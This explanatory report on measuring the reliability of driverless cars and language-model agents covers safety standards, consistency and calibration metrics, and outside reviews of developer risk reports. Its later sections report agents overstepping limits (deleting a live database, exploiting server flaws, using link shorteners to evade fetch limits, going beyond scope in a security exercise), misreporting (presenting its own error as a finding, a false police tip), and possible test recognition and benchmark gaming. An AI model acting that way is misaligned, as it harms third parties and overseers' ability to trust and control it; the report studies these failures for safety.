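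Conservative Bayesian inference offers a compromise, using the old miles as evidence to support the prior confidence θ. Suppose engineers are 90% sure (θ = 0.9) that an update has left the rate of serious crashes at or below 0.02 per million miles. The formula then requires about 3.9 million miles without such a crash, or one week of the fleet's driving. The engineers would need a good reason for the 90%, such as that the update was small and they had thoroughly tested everything it could affect.

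The school-bus recall shows why a software correction can't be assumed to work just because it has been installed. Waymo said that its corrective software was on every car by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, and most of the incidents reported to it had happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's mileage had grown and people were watching its cars more closely, so the number of incidents doesn't show whether the rate went up or down, but a complete correction would have prevented the later incidents.

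### Four standards for one car

Berk and colleagues observed that ISO 26262 does not apply directly to machine vision. Standards bodies have since added documents for the hazards it leaves out, and the same missed pedestrian can come under a different one depending on the cause:

| Standard | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | The lidar's laser fails |
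| ISO 21448 | Hazards when everything works as designed, and foreseeable misuse | The lidar works but the pedestrian's dark coat reflects too little light |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their training data | The training images contain too few people pushing bicycles |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle | The developer cannot justify the claim that the car detects pedestrians well enough |

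ISO 21448, published in 2022, divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. They must also set their own criterion for how much risk may remain. For Uber's design, the crossing in Tempe was an unknown hazardous scenario, although such crossings are familiar to pedestrians.

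ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both of the other ISO documents to learned components. It calls for developers to derive safety requirements for the component and its data, and to keep checking them after release. UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists what a safety case must cover and requires an independent assessment. Developers must also define measurements that would show, in service, that a claim in the safety case was wrong. One such measurement would be the number of stopped school buses the taxis pass per thousand they encounter, which would require also counting the buses they stop for. None of the four standards sets a maximum rate of perception errors or crashes.

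## Language-model agents: measuring reliability when tasks are open-ended

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads an instruction in ordinary words, chooses an action such as a web search, examines the result, and continues until it judges the task finished. A driverless taxi does one job, and most of its driving resembles driving it has done before, but the same agent might book a flight and then repair a database. Developers usually rate agents by their average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. For example, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for its model GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for computer use. A buyer can use that score to compare models, but it is not the probability that the agent will complete a particular user's next task.

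### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of completing any task, while agent B always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the others. A benchmark that runs each task once would give both a score of about 80%. Repeating each task five times separates them:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks with at least one success in five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
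| Tasks with five successes in five runs | 33% | 80% |

Users soon learn which tasks to give B, but they can't do this with A because it can fail on any task. A is the better choice when answers are easy to check and failures do no harm, since the user can try again. Mistakes such as issuing a wrong refund or deleting a file are harder to undo.

Five runs give little information about any single task, though. A would pass all five on a third of the tasks and look perfectly dependable on them. By the zero-failure bound, fifty runs of one task without a failure show only that the agent's failure rate on it is below about 6%, and the result applies only to that task. A sepsis alert always receives the same kinds of input, but an agent's users can ask for anything they can put into words, so nobody can specify its operational profile in advance.

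Averages also hide differences between kinds of task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on an index of many benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164, so a programmer who chose by the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software.

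### Twelve measurements of 15 models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure what the average leaves out. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and defined twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions and costs across repeated runs |
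| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success (three metrics) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Although a program can check this exactly, they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, including wrong answer keys.

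Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers turned off the random choice of words, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed formats and with simulated faults in a fifth of tool calls.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and near zero on GAIA. Every model had low outcome consistency, often failing on tasks it had completed in another run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled tool faults well, but many became less accurate when a request was reworded. The newest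 models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

Some of these results depend on how the metrics work. Outcome consistency for a task with success rate p is

(2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. It equals 1 when every run has the same outcome and 0 when half the runs succeed. Agent B scores 1 and agent A scores 0.36. But an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time on every task scores 0.81, because the formula rewards steady failure as much as steady success. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more. Part of the explanation may be that smaller models fail the same hard tasks every time.

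Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its measured score averages 0.2 because some tasks produce four or five identical outcomes by chance.

The fault test was mild because the test program, according to its published outline, retries a faulty call up to three times before returning an error to the agent. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so when a fifth of calls are faulty, the agent sees an error in only about 2% of all calls. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle a real outage.

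Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. They argue that their metrics could have given early warning of real incidents, such as when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. But their tests are too small to be likely to catch a rare failure of this kind. If an agent did this once in 1,000 runs, there would be a 12% chance of seeing it in 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each).

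Their argument about autonomy is more convincing. If a programmer reviews an agent's code before using it, an unpredictable error wastes some time, but if the agent's action is final, the error reaches a customer or a database. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may therefore be a useful assistant but unfit to work alone.

### How far to trust an agent's own confidence

Review would take less work if agents could flag their doubtful answers. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues prompted the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. People who use commercial models through the standard interfaces usually have no better measure of confidence, because they cannot inspect a model's internal calculations.

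An agent's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. Agent C states 70% confidence every time. Agent D states 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed. C is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check. D's figures are off by 5 points on its successes and 30 on its failures, but a user who accepts only answers above 90% will never accept a wrong one.

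What D has is discrimination, the chance that a success gets a higher confidence than a failure. This is the AUC that hospitals use for sepsis models. The Brier score combines it with calibration. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues use, it is

1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

with an outcome of 1 for success and 0 for failure. C scores 0.79 and D scores 0.97.

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that on τ-bench the simulated customer's replies may give the agent a clue about whether it has succeeded. On open-ended tasks, agents have become better at estimating how often they are right, but not at telling which answers are wrong. A manager could use their confidence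 figures to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to decide which answers to check.

Measured calibration improved when the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Longer tasks and real work

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. A common way to describe an agent is by the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Call this length h. If the agent's chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of work, its success rate on a task of length L is

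2^(−L/h)

For an agent with an h of eight hours, the formula gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds |

An agent that completes long tasks 50% of the time can therefore be limited to very short tasks at the success rates that unsupervised work requires. This estimate assumes a constant failure rate. The task lengths for high success rates are shorter than estimated if some tasks of a given length are much harder than others, and longer if the agent becomes more error-prone as a task goes on.

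The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models than Rabanser and colleagues did, on work its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, not far from the 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld. But Epoch would have rejected all of the work these models produced or sent it back for revision.

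An agent can meet most of the criteria it is scored on and still finish few tasks. If a task has ten criteria and the agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten 1.3% of the time. At 82% per criterion, it does so 14% of the time.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. An agent that mistakes its own error for a finding is unlikely to give a low confidence rating, so a reviewer would have to find the error without that warning.

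*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to doubt their self-assessments.

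Epoch's standard is closer to actual use than a benchmark with short factual answers, but it covers one organisation's work and depends on its reviewers' judgement. The set of tasks also changes. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the average down, so the score is a poor measure of how much work agents can do overall. An agent that succeeds most of the time is reliable enough to make a chart that someone will look at before publication, but not to make a payment.

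### Failures found on real websites

Agents with access to the internet can also fail in ways that no benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that the company found in its records:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
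- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged the effects minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases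 and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

Like a failure table, that list of prohibitions was incomplete. Its author had thought of several harmful things an agent can do on a web page but missed one. An engineer can now prohibit false reports to the police, but that does not help with the next omission. The delay also matters. The website had marked the 18 July tip as spam, so the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

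Calculating a rate for such incidents requires counting the occasions on which they could have happened and finding every incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard the search is. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fourth case turned up in a set of transcripts this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the same four cases and no others as serious.

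Finding all four known cases is reassuring but weak evidence. Even if the cases were independent, a scan that misses half of all cases would find all four about 6% of the time. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to spot. The reviewer was also a version of the model under review. Rabanser and colleagues warn that monitors built from agents have the same reliability problems as the agents they supervise.

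An outside test produced a much higher rate than three cases in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21% (95% confidence interval about 10% to 36%), nearly 10,000 times the rate in the transcripts.

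Most of that difference probably comes from the test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and counted any action outside the scope of the exercise, while Anthropic counted unauthorised access to other organisations' systems across many tests and models. Neither figure measures how often Claude misbehaves for customers. Their tasks are different, and the models they use have security safeguards that the testers had switched off.

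### When a model can recognise a test

A pressure transmitter responds the same way whether the pressure comes from a technician's pump or from the process. The zero-failure bound and every other calculation from tests assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A language model's input during a test, however, often contains clues that it is a test, such as invented company names, a conveniently placed password or the format of a well-known benchmark. If training has rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations with such clues, the model may behave worse without them. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

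Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of n tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Only the other (1 − r)n tests are evidence about its behaviour in use, so after a clean run the bound on its failure rate rises from 3/n to

3 / ((1 − r)n)

With 3,000 clean tests and an r of 0.99, the upper bound on the failure rate is 10% instead of 0.1%. The formula has the same form as the correction for unreported sensor failures, and the same weakness, because someone has to estimate the unknown fraction. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes.

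A related problem arises when developers train a model on tasks like those in the test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results on various alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. If it did, a good score would be weak evidence of how a model behaves on other tasks.

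A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In the four incidents of unauthorised access, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An action that is harmless in an exercise can do damage on someone's real servers.

More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise as tests, but they also put outsiders at risk. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its security tests, and Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Both decisions protect the public, but they also make the tests less like real use and may give models another clue that they are being tested.

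### Developers' claims and outside reviews

Developers know the most about their models, but they also have an interest in the results. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model it tested, on computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour. The ranking may well be fair, because OpenAI used the same general-purpose software for every model and left out the extra protections its customers normally get. But it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour are not a representative sample of what customers ask for.

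In its August report, Anthropic made the broader claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for the nonprofit evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

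The reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement. In simplified form,

P(catastrophe) = P(model attempts it) × P(attempt succeeds)

If a model is too weak to succeed, the risk is small however likely it is to try. Suppose an attempt succeeds one time in 10,000 with this year's model and one time in ten with a later one. The risk is then 1,000 times higher, even though the later model is no more likely to try. An assessment that relies on a low chance of success has to be repeated for each more capable model, with tests that can still measure capability.

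According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further gains. The company also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

METR's reviews of the section on models that automate research and development followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

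These reviewers depended on Anthropic for their evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. After reading examples that the public version left out, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had much more non-public data for its November review, and Anthropic kept the right to redact the review.
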